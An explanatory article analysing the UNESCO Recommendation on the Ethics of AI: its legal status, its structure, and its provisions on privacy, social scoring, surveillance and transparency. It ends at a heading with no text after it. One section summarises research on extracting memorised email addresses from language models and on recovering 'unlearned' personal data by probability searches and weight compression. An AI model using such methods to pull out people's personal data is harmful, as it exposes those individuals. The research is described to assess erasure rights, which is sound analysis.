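# The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: privacy, transparency and non-discrimination

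## What is the UNESCO Recommendation, and does it bind anyone?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is an international text on how governments, companies and others should develop and use AI. The 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021, and UNESCO published it in 2022. Its subjects range from the carbon footprint of AI to endangered languages. It centres on ten principles, and three of them (privacy, transparency and non-discrimination) cover matters on which many countries already had laws.

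The Recommendation is not legally binding, but UNESCO's members owe the organisation some procedural duties whenever it adopts a recommendation. Much of this one also repeats human rights treaties that already bind the states party to them.

### Why UNESCO took up AI

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945, gives UNESCO the purpose of contributing to peace and security through cooperation between nations in education, science and culture, so as to further respect for justice, the rule of law and human rights. The article that sets out this purpose also forbids UNESCO to intervene in member states' affairs that are "essentially within their domestic jurisdiction". UNESCO can propose rules to its members and help to apply those rules, but it cannot make laws for them.

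UNESCO came to work on the ethics of science, adopting a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and another on bioethics in 2005. In 2018 Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, launched a project on AI. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST, produced a preliminary study in 2019. That November the General Conference, the assembly in which each member state has one vote, asked Azoulay to prepare a text. She argued that AI was developing quickly, with large benefits and large risks, and that this called for a global accord, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, a news agency report from the week of the adoption.

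The OECD and the European Union already had AI principles of their own. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that government delegates justified UNESCO's involvement by its almost universal membership, its experience in the ethics of science and its focus on human rights. Delegates to a UNESCO meeting were likely to favour UNESCO, but their point about membership is solid. In the Recommendation's preamble, the states noted that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

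### Conventions, recommendations and declarations

UNESCO sets international standards in three main forms, and the form largely determines whether a standard is legally binding. A convention is a treaty, binding on the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs no ratification. UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) defines it as a text in which the General Conference sets out "principles and norms" for handling a question internationally and asks member states to apply them, by legislation or otherwise. Adopting a convention takes a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority. If a draft convention wins only a simple majority, the General Conference may turn it into a draft recommendation, which suggests that recommendations rank lower.

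The article on conventions and recommendations in UNESCO's constitution does not mention declarations. UNESCO describes them as statements of principles and norms intended to inspire what states do. Although declarations are a weak form of instrument, they can have some effect. In the preamble to UNESCO's *International Declaration on Human Genetic Data*, the General Conference noted that states had drawn on the 1997 genome declaration for their own legislation and ethical codes. UNESCO is describing its own success here, so the claim calls for some caution.

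The General Conference chose to adopt a recommendation on AI, which gives member states two duties. First, Article IV(4) of UNESCO's constitution gives them one year from the close of the session to submit the recommendation to their "competent authorities", the national bodies with the power to act on it. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so the deadline was 24 November 2022. Submitting the text does not mean applying it, and a ministry or parliament that receives it may do nothing. Second, Article VIII requires member states to report to UNESCO on "the action taken", at times the General Conference sets. Under the 1996 rules, the first reports were due at least two months before the next ordinary session, though the timetable may have changed since then.

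These duties are binding because states accept UNESCO's constitution as a treaty when they join. The United States followed the 2021 negotiations as a non-member, so it had neither duty.

The content of the Recommendation, however, is soft law, meaning an agreed international text that states are expected to follow but that does not bind them legally. International instruments are numerous and differ widely in their legal effect. OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices* estimates that some 50 organisations have together produced about 70,000 of them. The value of a soft-law text depends on how seriously governments take it. Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to UNESCO's texts on education, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO recommendations even though these are non-binding. The wording of the AI text makes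 that claim a little harder to make.

### "On a voluntary basis"

The Recommendation has three short clauses between its preamble and paragraph 1. The General Conference adopts the text in clause 1. In clause 2, it asks member states to put the text into effect "on a voluntary basis". Each state should do this through new laws or any other measures that are "required", while respecting its own constitutional practice and international law. In clause 3, it recommends that they involve all stakeholders, including businesses, and bring the text to the attention of the bodies that work with AI.

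Clause 2 leaves nearly every practical choice to the state. A government may pass a statute, issue guidance, set up a regulator or change how it buys software, and it judges for itself which of these is "required". Whatever it does must conform to international law, including human rights law.

Most of this wording is standard, but the phrase "on a voluntary basis", which Russia proposed during the negotiations, is not. It doesn't appear in the matching clause of the recommendation on open science that UNESCO (2021) adopted on the same day. The 2019 recommendation on open educational resources, reproduced in full by X5GON, a project that builds technology for such resources, doesn't include it either. In both of those texts, the General Conference also recommends that states report to UNESCO on what they have done, but the AI text has no such clause.

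The differences change very little legally. A recommendation is voluntary in any case, as several delegations pointed out, and the duty to report comes from UNESCO's constitution whether or not a text repeats it. According to UNESCO's announcement (2021), Azoulay said at the adoption that UNESCO would ask states to report regularly. The phrase probably does matter politically, because ministers can quote it when campaigners accuse them of ignoring the Recommendation.

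### Four values, ten principles, eleven policy areas

The body of the Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 1 to 8 cover the scope and aims. Four values come next: human rights and human dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The ten principles follow.

| Principle | Paragraphs | Main demand |
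|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | 25–26 | No use of AI beyond what a legitimate aim needs |
| Safety and security | 27 | Prevention of accidental harm and of attacks |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 28–30 | Reasonable efforts against biased outcomes; access for all |
| Sustainability | 31 | Continuous assessment of social, economic and environmental effects |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | 32–34 | Protection of privacy and personal data at every stage |
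| Human oversight and determination | 35–36 | A person or existing legal entity always responsible |
| Transparency and explainability | 37–41 | Notice that AI played a part in a decision, and access to reasons |
| Responsibility and accountability | 42–43 | Oversight, audit and protection for whistle-blowers |
| Awareness and literacy | 44–45 | Public education about AI and data |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | 46–47 | Wide participation; respect for international law and sovereignty in the use of data |

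The longest part, paragraphs 48 to 130, sets out policy actions for governments in eleven areas: ethical impact assessment (a study of an AI system's effects on rights, society and the environment), governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. The last eleven paragraphs cover monitoring, promotion and interpretation.

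The three layers are supposed to run from the general to the concrete. Under paragraph 10, values are "motivating ideals", and principles spell them out so that governments can turn them into policy more easily. Under paragraph 48, the policy actions put both into practice. The common purpose, set out in paragraph 12, is that people should have good reason to trust AI systems. On this view, trustworthiness results when governments and companies carry out the principles, so it doesn't need to be an eleventh principle.

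The Recommendation's values, principles and policy actions can bear on the same subject, such as health care. Human dignity is one of the values, and under paragraph 15, AI systems that care for vulnerable people should never treat them as objects. Under paragraph 36, one of the principles, humans should as a rule make life-and-death decisions. Under paragraph 123, one of the policy actions, states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. These paragraphs don't refer to one another, so anyone who applies the Recommendation has to find such connections themselves. Paragraph 140 supports this approach, since it calls for the text to be read as a whole.

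Under paragraph 9, everyone involved with an AI system should respect the Recommendation's values and principles "in the first place", without waiting for a law that requires it. States should also change their laws to promote these values and principles "where needed and appropriate".

### Which systems, and which people

In paragraph 2, the states described AI systems instead of defining AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. The paragraph describes AI systems as able to process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically involves some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It also names methods, including machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from data, and machine reasoning, which includes planning, search and optimisation. The negotiators had argued over whether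 the text covered only technical systems or also the wider social arrangements around them. They settled this by deleting the word "technical", to take in the broadest range of systems.

The Recommendation's description of AI systems is somewhat loose. Paragraph 2 refers to a "capacity to learn", which a fixed scoring formula in a spreadsheet does not have, but some of the reasoning methods it lists need not involve learning from data. This would be a serious defect in a statute with fines attached, but it matters less in a voluntary text, and it has let the description remain usable through several generations of AI systems since 2021.

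Two other terms defined in paragraph 2 recur throughout. The *life cycle* of an AI system is every stage from research and design through use to the system's end, including financing, trade, maintenance and disassembly. An *AI actor* is any person or organisation involved in at least one of those stages, such as an engineer, company, investor, university or end-user. Having a loan application scored by an AI system does not by itself make someone an AI actor, but the principles protect people in that position.

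The category of "AI actors" is so wide that a duty placed on them could apply to everyone, leaving no one responsible in practice. Paragraph 42 partly addresses this problem by tying each actor's responsibility to its role in the AI life cycle, but the Recommendation never divides the work between, for example, a developer and the hospital that buys its product.

The Recommendation does not define *personal data*. In data protection law, the term means information about an identified or identifiable person, and nothing in the text suggests a different meaning.

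Paragraph 4 addresses the Recommendation to member states, both as lawmakers on AI and as AI actors themselves, since governments build, buy and use these systems. All other AI actors receive "ethical guidance". So paragraph 29, on avoiding biased outcomes, is direct advice to companies, but any legal duty has to come from their governments.

### "Must" and "should"

Most demands in the Recommendation use "should". "Must" is rarer and appears mostly where states or companies have a legal duty from another source. Human rights "must be respected" (paragraph 16), as must privacy (paragraph 32) and international law and national sovereignty in the use of data (paragraph 46). Everyone involved "must comply" with the environmental law that applies to them (paragraph 18).

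The pattern has exceptions. Paragraph 86 uses "must" for the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of proof is a reason for caution, in cases where nobody can show that an AI application will work as intended or has adequate safeguards. Few states would accept that they already owed such a duty. Paragraph 26 uses only "should" for one of the document's most striking prohibitions, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour. IPS observed at the time that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents.

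Neither verb creates a legal duty, because under clause 2 states apply every provision voluntarily. The choice of verb is still useful evidence of where the states believed they were restating law.

### When principles collide

The Recommendation's ten principles will sometimes conflict. For example, publishing the data behind a system makes it more transparent but may expose the people in the data, a conflict mentioned in paragraph 38. The Recommendation does not rank the principles. Under paragraph 11, whoever faces a conflict must assess it in context, considering proportionality and complying with human rights, and will usually need to consult the people affected and carry out an impact assessment.

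The rule is stricter for human rights. Any limitation on them "must have a lawful basis, and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate", and must also be consistent with the state's obligations under international law. The drafters did not explain these words, which are familiar from human rights law. Suppose a city wants face-recognition cameras in its railway stations to find missing children. A lawful basis means that some law permits the cameras, so the police cannot decide on their own to install them. Reasonableness concerns the aim and whether the cameras are a sensible way to pursue it. The cameras are not necessary if ordinary patrols or a public appeal would work as well. Proportionality is the hardest test here, because the system would scan every passenger every day for a few searches a year. The city has to pass all of these tests.

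This stricter rule protects some principles more than others. Paragraph 32 calls privacy a right, while paragraph 38 says only that people "should" be told when an algorithm informed a decision. Paragraph 37 does, however, connect transparency to the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. So when transparency and privacy conflict, whoever wants to limit privacy will usually need the stronger justification.

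During the negotiations, some governments worried that ethical principles might displace human rights law. According to UNESCO, delegates insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethics as guidance while the technology changes quickly. Under paragraph 141, the last in the document, nobody may read the Recommendation as changing or weakening the rights and duties that states have under international law, or as permission to act against human rights, human dignity or the environment. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, one of the treaties listed in the preamble, therefore has the same treaty obligations as it had before November 2021, whether the Recommendation says "should" or "must".

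## What does it ask for on privacy and personal data?

The Recommendation sets out its privacy principle in paragraphs 32 to 34. UNESCO's member states call privacy a right essential to human dignity, autonomy and agency, and extend its protection to every step from collecting data to deleting it (paragraph 32). They ask for data protection frameworks that are backed by courts and draw on existing international standards (paragraph 33). The people who build and run AI systems need to assess privacy risks and be accountable for how they protect personal information (paragraph 34). Paragraphs 71 to 77, the policy area on data, contain the detail for governments.

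Little of this was new in 2021. A government that already had a data protection law could agree to most of it without changing anything. Two passages go further. Paragraph 26 has a hard-to-interpret sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance. Paragraph 73 includes a right to erase personal data in AI systems, which is difficult to carry out.

### Legal basis and consent

Under paragraph 33, anyone who processes personal data needs a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis, "including informed consent". A legal basis is what makes the processing lawful, such as a customer's agreement or a statute that requires a tax office to keep records.

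The word "including" could mean that consent is always required or that it is one legal basis among several. The second reading is much more plausible, because no tax office could work under the first and paragraph 76, on datasets for AI, mentions consent only "when required by law". So a company may train a model on personal data without asking for consent, provided its national law supplies another legal basis. The Recommendation doesn't list acceptable legal bases, which leaves a lot to national law.

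The rule for health care is stricter. Under paragraph 123, states should ensure that people know when an AI system analyses their data and that they give informed consent, "without preventing access to health care". The last condition matters because a patient who would lose treatment by refusing does not have a free choice. If a hospital wanted to train a tumour-detection model on ten years of stored scans, paragraph 123, read literally, would require it to trace every patient, including those who have moved away, and would bar it from using the scans of those who have died. Many health services would want an exception for research under strong safeguards. The paragraph has none, but a state can add one because applying the text is voluntary.

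Paragraph 104 sets a separate rule for schools. AI systems for learning should not extract sensitive information from pupils, and the data pupils generate "must not be subject to misuse", including commercial misuse.

### Rights, sensitive data and independent oversight

Paragraph 73 lists what a data protection framework should contain: transparency, accountability, safeguards for sensitive data, rights for data subjects (the people whom the data describe) and effective independent oversight. It gives little detail on how to apply them. A data subject can ask for access, but the text sets no deadline for the answer and no penalty for ignoring the request. It also does not explain what makes oversight independent. Most lawyers would say that a regulator who inspects a ministry's databases is not independent if the minister can dismiss them, but the text does not provide the reasons.

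The clause on cross-border transfers in paragraph 73 is badly drafted. It lumps together commercial uses of data, such as targeted advertising, and transfers abroad, and asks for "full compliance with data protection legislation" in both cases without specifying which country's legislation. If a company moves customer records from a country with a strict law to one with a weak law, the clause does not make clear whether the strict law still applies to them.

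Paragraph 74 describes sensitive data as data whose disclosure "may cause exceptional damage, injury or hardship to individuals". Its examples include criminal records, biometric, genetic and health data, and data on race, age, gender, language, religion, political opinion, social condition "and any other characteristics". This list covers nearly all personal data. A library's membership file with dates of birth would count as sensitive, though a leak of it would rarely cause anyone exceptional hardship. A legislator would do better to copy the test of exceptional harm than the list. The list's breadth also makes fairness harder to check, since anyone who wants to find out whether a system disadvantages women or an ethnic minority needs these data.

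### State control of data

Under paragraph 46, a state may regulate data generated in its territory or sent through it, because others must respect its sovereignty over data. That includes an email between two foreigners that crosses the country's cables.

This can help or harm the people concerned. A small country can use it to stop a foreign company from taking its citizens' medical records abroad. A government can also use it to make every messaging service store its data on local servers, within reach of the police. The paragraph requires states to act in line with international law and to base data protection on respect for privacy, which limits the second use on paper. The second use is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 73, in which the same states praise "a free flow of information internationally". Under paragraph 47, Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data should also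 be respected where relevant.

### Privacy impact assessments and privacy by design

A privacy impact assessment is a study, done before anyone processes the data, of the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them. According to paragraph 34, algorithmic systems "require" adequate assessments. Paragraph 72 is weaker and calls on governments to "strongly encourage" AI actors to carry them out. A state that only recommends assessments to its companies would satisfy paragraph 72 but seems unlikely to satisfy paragraph 34.

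Under paragraphs 34 and 72, the assessment should also cover social, ethical and economic effects. Suppose a bus company wants to plan its routes by tracking passengers' phones. An ordinary assessment would cover how long the company keeps the location traces, who can see them, and whether someone could use them to work out where a particular passenger lives. Under the Recommendation, the assessors should also consider whether the new routes will neglect older people who don't carry smartphones and whether drivers will lose shifts. These harms can occur even if the data never leak, so an assessment limited to leaks would miss them.

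This breadth has drawbacks, because an engineer who can judge encryption may know nothing about transport poverty, and an assessment that covers everything can become a form that nobody reads. Paragraph 72 partly addresses this by making the privacy study part of the wider ethical impact assessment. The Recommendation does not specify who should carry out the privacy study or how often they should repeat it.

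Privacy by design means building protection into a system from the start. The bus company could have each phone send only an hourly count of boardings at a stop, so there would be no record of anyone's journey for a thief or the police to obtain. Paragraph 34 asks for an "innovative use" of this approach but doesn't explain what counts as innovative. Paragraph 71 adds security measures and continual checks on the quality of training data.

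### The three-part test for choosing an AI method

Before any question about handling data comes the question of whether to use AI at all. Under paragraph 26, whoever chooses an AI system, or a particular AI method, should be able to justify the choice in three ways:

- The method is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- It does not infringe the Recommendation's values, and in particular does not violate human rights.
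- It suits the context and rests on "rigorous scientific foundations".

A school that wants to record attendance by face recognition has a legitimate aim, but a teacher with a list can do it in two minutes. Collecting every child's facial measurements is therefore disproportionate, and the plan fails the first part. Software meant to detect lying from a job applicant's expression fails the third part if no sound research supports it, however reasonable the employer's wish for honest staff.

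The test in paragraph 26 covers more cases than the rule in paragraph 11 on limiting human rights, which applies only when a right is at stake. A weather service that buys a forecasting model limits nobody's rights, but it should still be able to show that the model works and suits the purpose. Paragraph 57 sets out a procedure for public authorities. They should first assess whether adopting AI is appropriate, then which method to use, and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Private companies have no equivalent procedure, and paragraph 26 does not identify who should receive their justification.

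### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, at the end of paragraph 26, attracted most of the press coverage. UNESCO's press summary calls it an explicit ban, although its verb is only "should". Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who presented the text, says in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that the reason for it is that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights. The Recommendation does not define social scoring or mass surveillance.

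The clearest cases of social scoring come from Chinese cities. *China's social credit score*, by the analyst Vincent Brussee for the research institute MERICS, describes pilot schemes from the 2010s. Suining reportedly took points off residents for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for people who cheated in online games. A single score that applies across different parts of a person's life and disadvantages them is social scoring by any definition.

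Brussee describes the Chinese social credit system as fragmented, not very digital and aimed mostly at businesses. Paragraph 26 applies only to AI systems, so it does not cover scoring that clerks do by hand, however intrusive the scheme.

Other cases are open to argument:

- A bank's credit score rates people, but on their borrowing, and for the purpose of lending. Most governments would say that this is not social scoring. The answer is less obvious if the bank adds data about the customer's friends or shopping.
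- Rongcheng's revised scheme of 2021 is voluntary and gives only rewards. Brussee compares schemes of this kind to airline loyalty programmes. A resident who stays out of it still misses the rewards, and if those included a place in a good nursery, staying out would feel like a penalty.
- A welfare office may score claimants by their estimated risk of fraud. This resembles the bank's score if the office uses only benefit records, and Suining's if it uses neighbours' complaints or social media.

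The acceptable cases seem to be those in which the measured behaviour has a real connection to the decision. This is an interpretation, and a government is free to reject it.

A state clearly carries out mass surveillance if it identifies everyone who walks through a region by their face and stores their movements, without suspecting any of them of anything. Other cases differ by degree and are open to dispute. Police may scan a crowd for ten wanted people and delete every other face within a second, so they check everyone but store few records. An epidemic team may use location data from millions of phones, but only as totals for each district. The text's reference to mass surveillance "purposes" adds further doubt, because an advertising company that follows people across thousands of websites may collect more than many police forces do, and can reply that its purpose is to sell advertising.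 A system that the sentence on mass surveillance doesn't cover still has to pass the three-part test, which requires any limit on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

One objection is that states practising mass surveillance also adopted the text. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" during the negotiations, IPS reported, but neither they nor Ramos named any country. The South China Morning Post cited a 2021 count by the research firm Comparitech, in which 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities were Chinese. Adoption did not end mass surveillance. *The party's AI* (2025), from ASPI, a defence think tank that the Australian government founded, has a chapter on AI surveillance of ethnic minorities, including the monitoring of public opinion in minority languages. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article in ASPI's magazine,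 The Strategist, concludes that the Chinese authorities already use generative AI to deepen repression. ASPI is a critic of Beijing, but there is little doubt about the direction of its evidence.

So a state's vote for the Recommendation is not evidence that it complies. Agreeing on social scoring also required little policy change from China. According to Brussee, its central authorities had declared in 2019, two years before the vote, that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Official policy has formally remained consistent with that declaration. Beijing Review, a state magazine, reported in 2025 on a guideline against excessive use of personal data in credit evaluation, and the April 2026 plan summarised by the law firm CMS is about rating companies. A national law on social credit was still not in force in January 2026, according to *Social Credit System Development Law*,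 a page on NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation.

The vagueness of "mass surveillance" is more damaging. Brussee thinks that Beijing has no need to score a whole population, because it has covert tools for suppressing particular groups of dissidents. A government that watches one minority or a few thousand activists can claim that its surveillance is targeted and that paragraph 26 doesn't apply. This surveillance would still violate human rights law, but the Recommendation's most quoted sentence might not cover it.

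The sentence still has some value. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) welcomed it as language missing from the European Commission's draft AI law of the time. It is probably most useful in democracies. They may need it least, but they buy face-recognition cameras too, and their courts, journalists and opposition parties can use a text that their own government supported.

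### How a trained model holds on to personal data

The right to access and erase in paragraph 73 applies to personal data "in AI systems", except in "certain circumstances in compliance with international law". Much of an AI system is ordinary storage, such as training files, logs of users' conversations or the customer database that a chatbot consults, and a company can search these and delete one person's entries. Removing a person's data from the trained model is harder.

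A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which initially contain no information about anyone. The developer's training program feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights reflect grammar, facts and common phrases.

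A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict its digits only by retaining them. When the same number occurs in many documents, the adjustments that make the model more likely to produce it add up. The model stores the number as a tendency to produce certain digits after a certain name, spread over weights that it also uses for everything else, so an engineer cannot delete it like an entry in a list.

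*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this with GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Its training data included the Enron emails, a large collection of messages from a bankrupt American energy company. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with only a blank email header, and its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the collection over three runs. Models readily invent plausible addresses, so the researchers counted only those they found in the training data.

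*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) controls better for lucky guesses. It tested a model that fills gaps in a text, after additional training on part of the Enron collection. Depending on where the gap was, the model restored between 1.95% and 6.33% of the email addresses in that training data, but never more than 0.12% of those in Enron messages it had not been trained on.

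Some researchers think the danger is smaller than such results suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models in 32 languages, all trained on a public multilingual collection of web pages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data and let it continue the text. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt usually made the answer easy to guess, because on average it already contained about 90% of the address or 85% of the number. For instance, a fax number that differed by one digit might come just before the phone number. When the overlap was below half, the models almost never succeeded. Many of the addresses they produced from a name alone followed the pattern firstname.lastname@gmail,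 which anyone could guess.

This is a good reason not to count every correct address as memorized, but it doesn't explain away the Enron results, because a blank header contains no clues to the address. The most likely explanation for the difference is repetition. Colleagues' addresses recur throughout a company's emails, while an address on a web page may occur only once. Luo and colleagues also did not study additional training on specialized collections, which is how a hospital or a bank would adapt a model to its own records, or examine the models' internal workings. Their models are small by the standards of 2026.

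The finding about guesses creates a problem for paragraph 73. If a model gives Maria Rossi's correct address only because most people's addresses look like that, it discloses her address even though it holds no data about her that anyone could erase.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

The thorough remedy is to remove the person's data from the training files and train a new model without it. For a large model, this costs far too much to repeat for each request, and someone has to find every copy of the data first. Retraining also doesn't prevent the new model from making guesses about the person, or remove copies of the old model that other people have downloaded.

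Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining a model from scratch. The developer adjusts the existing model's weights until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. One method reverses the training process on the unwanted answers to make them less likely, while keeping the model's behaviour steady on other data. Another trains the model to reply "I don't know".

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning methods remove information or hide it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and wrote 6,400 question-and-answer pairs about them. They trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both models gave every answer word for word. They then applied five unlearning methods to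 the details of a few people and tried to recover those details.

If an unlearning method makes the right answer as unlikely as possible, that answer should be at the very bottom of the model's ranking. Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so the researchers picked the *least* likely letter or digit at each position, depending on which belonged there. After unlearning by the backwards method with a steadying term, the DeepSeek model answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, and by the usual measure it had forgotten everything. Picking the least likely characters still brought back nearly 97% of the postcode information.

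For the model that had learned to decline, the researchers did the reverse and prevented it from saying "I don't know" by picking the most likely valid character. In the table, an error of 0 means every answer was right, and 1 is the worst possible score.

| Detail to forget | Error when asked directly | Error after the researchers' search |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
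| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The same search did no better than chance on a DeepSeek model trained without the details in question. One of the five methods, negative preference optimisation, resisted the simple searches fairly well, but a broader search still did better than random guessing. The settings that protected the data best also tended to damage the model's general abilities.

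The experiment has limits. The models had memorised the data perfectly, which real models rarely do, and the postcode test covered only five people. The researchers also needed full access to the model's probabilities and knew the format of what they were looking for. Ordinary chatbot users don't have this access, but the developer and anyone who downloads an open model do. Hu and colleagues consider their searches simple, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

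Developers can also undo unlearning by accident. They often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression to four bits per weight brought back up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. In the private-data experiment, compression alone recovered little, so results for general knowledge don't carry over directly to personal details. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that survived four-bit compression in tests on news articles and books, but those tests don't show whether it would survive a search like that of Hu and colleagues.

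With an output filter, the company checks what the model is about to write and blocks the address or phone number. This works against ordinary users for as long as the company runs the model on its own computers, and it is the only one of the three remedies that also stops correct guesses. But the filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the data remain in the model. The company may also have to keep the address, or a coded version of it, on a list of things to block, which conflicts with the aim of erasing it.

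Paragraph 73 does not settle which of these counts as erasing, and it can be read leniently or strictly. In its press summary, UNESCO spoke of people being able to "access or even erase records", which supports the lenient reading because a model's weights are not records in any usual sense. On that reading, a company could delete the files, add a filter and stop there. The ordinary meaning of "erase" supports the strict reading, that the information should no longer be recoverable, and on the evidence so far only retraining reliably achieves that. A state that takes the strict view will either make large models very expensive to correct or rely heavily on the exception for "certain circumstances".

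The right of access is similarly difficult to apply, because a company that queries its own model about someone can't easily tell whether the answer comes from the training data or is a guess. These difficulties make the principle's routine requirements more important than they look. Leaving phone numbers out of the training data is much easier than removing them from the weights, and an assessment before training is the time to decide whether to leave them out.

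### Open data

The Recommendation calls for more data sharing as well as more protection. Under paragraph 75, governments should promote open data, including repositories for data that they fund or hold. Under paragraph 77, they should treat data as a digital commons "where appropriate" and encourage companies to share their data for research, innovation or public benefit. One good reason for this is that a university in a poor country cannot study AI seriously if a few foreign companies hold all the data. Paragraph 109 singles out researchers in low- and middle-income countries for access.

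The Enron emails show how opening data to the public can conflict with paragraph 73. Investigators published the emails, researchers found them very useful, and copies spread widely. Two decades later, a model trained on them outputs the senders' addresses when prompted with a blank form. Someone who objects now can ask one company to delete its copy, but nobody can recall the others. Publishing personal data is almost irreversible, so a right to erase it means little afterwards.

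The Recommendation addresses the tension between open data and privacy in general terms. The sharing in paragraph 75 should be "safe, fair, legal and ethical", the platforms in paragraph 77 should be "trusted and secured", and company data that researchers use under paragraph 109 should meet privacy standards. Paragraph 75 also mentions data trusts, in which an independent body decides who may use a dataset and for what. This is a workable compromise for hospital records, since researchers can study them without taking a copy. But it is hardly open data in the usual sense, which anyone can use freely, like rainfall measurements or bus timetables. Paragraphs 75 to 77 do not mention anonymising records about people or rank openness against privacy. A ministry that has to choose between the two would have to rely on the contextual assessment in paragraph 11, where privacy has the advantage of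 being a human right.

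## What does it ask for on transparency and explanation?

In the transparency principle (paragraphs 37 to 41), UNESCO's member states agreed that people should know when AI has informed a decision about them, be able to ask for more information, and learn the reasons if the decision affects their rights. They should also be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. Under paragraph 70, governments should set clear requirements for all this, and paragraph 127 adds a duty about machines that imitate living beings.

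An organisation can do most of this easily, but giving the reasons can be difficult. For a simple scoring formula, the reasons can be stated exactly. However, nobody can yet fully explain how a large neural network reaches its output, and the explanations such networks generate for their own outputs often omit something that influenced the result.

### Who owes what to whom

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When |
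|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that AI made or informed a decision (38) | Not specified | The people concerned | Whenever it did |
| Giving explanatory information (38) | The "relevant AI actor" or public institution | The same people | On request |
| Giving access to the reasons (38) | Not specified | The individual | When the decision affects rights and freedoms |
| Hearing the person's case and correcting errors (38) | A designated member of staff at the company or institution | The individual | When the decision affects rights and freedoms |
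| Explaining a decision without waiting for a request (40) | Not specified | The end user | When the effect is lasting, hard to reverse or risky |
| Saying that a product or service uses AI (38) | AI actors | Users | In a "proper and timely manner" |
| Sharing code or datasets (39) | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly, when there is a serious threat of harm to human rights |
| Making clear whether a user is dealing with a living being or an AI imitation (127) | Member states | Users | During the interaction |
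| Setting clear rules on transparency (70) | Member states | Not specified | No deadline |

The first duty covers much more than automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement. If a program ranks applications for a secondary school and an official then allocates the places, the official makes the decision, but parents should still be told that the program informed it. The wording also covers trivial cases. A clerk who lets software sort emails by urgency has arguably made decisions with the help of AI, but if the office sent out a notice each time, people would soon start ignoring notices.

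The parents can then ask for explanatory information, such as what the program does and which data it uses. If the refusal affects their daughter's right to education, they should also have access to the reasons for it. The text defines neither "explanatory information" nor "reasons", but this seems the most natural way to distinguish them. Paragraph 40 removes the need to ask when the effect on someone is "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". Losing a school place for several years meets that test, unlike a bad film recommendation.

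The most useful of these duties is probably to let people put their case to a member of staff. That person has to be "able to review and correct the decision", so a call-centre worker who can only read out the score doesn't qualify. But the Recommendation sets no time limit for a reply, and paragraph 38 doesn't stop the reviewer from running the same data through the same program and getting the same answer.

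Governments argued over the clause on code and datasets during the negotiations, and its wording is cautious. Transparency "may also require" sharing them, but the text does not specify who would share them or with whom. A company could satisfy the clause by sharing them with the public, a court or an auditor sworn to secrecy. Sharing with an auditor fits best with paragraphs 43 and 53, which call for external review and for systems that outsiders can audit.

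Paragraph 127 is mostly about chatbots and robots. Users should be able to refuse to deal with a machine and ask for a person, so a company whose telephone line has no human staff would not comply. Users should also be told what they are dealing with, which can be harder. If a care home gives residents with dementia a robotic cat, some of them will believe it is alive even if it is labelled as a robot, and the paragraph has no exception for them.

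Paragraph 113 sets a similar duty for online platforms, which should promptly tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. Because the Recommendation is soft law, a refused applicant can't enforce paragraph 38 in court and has to rely on national or EU law.

### Why explanations matter for fair trials

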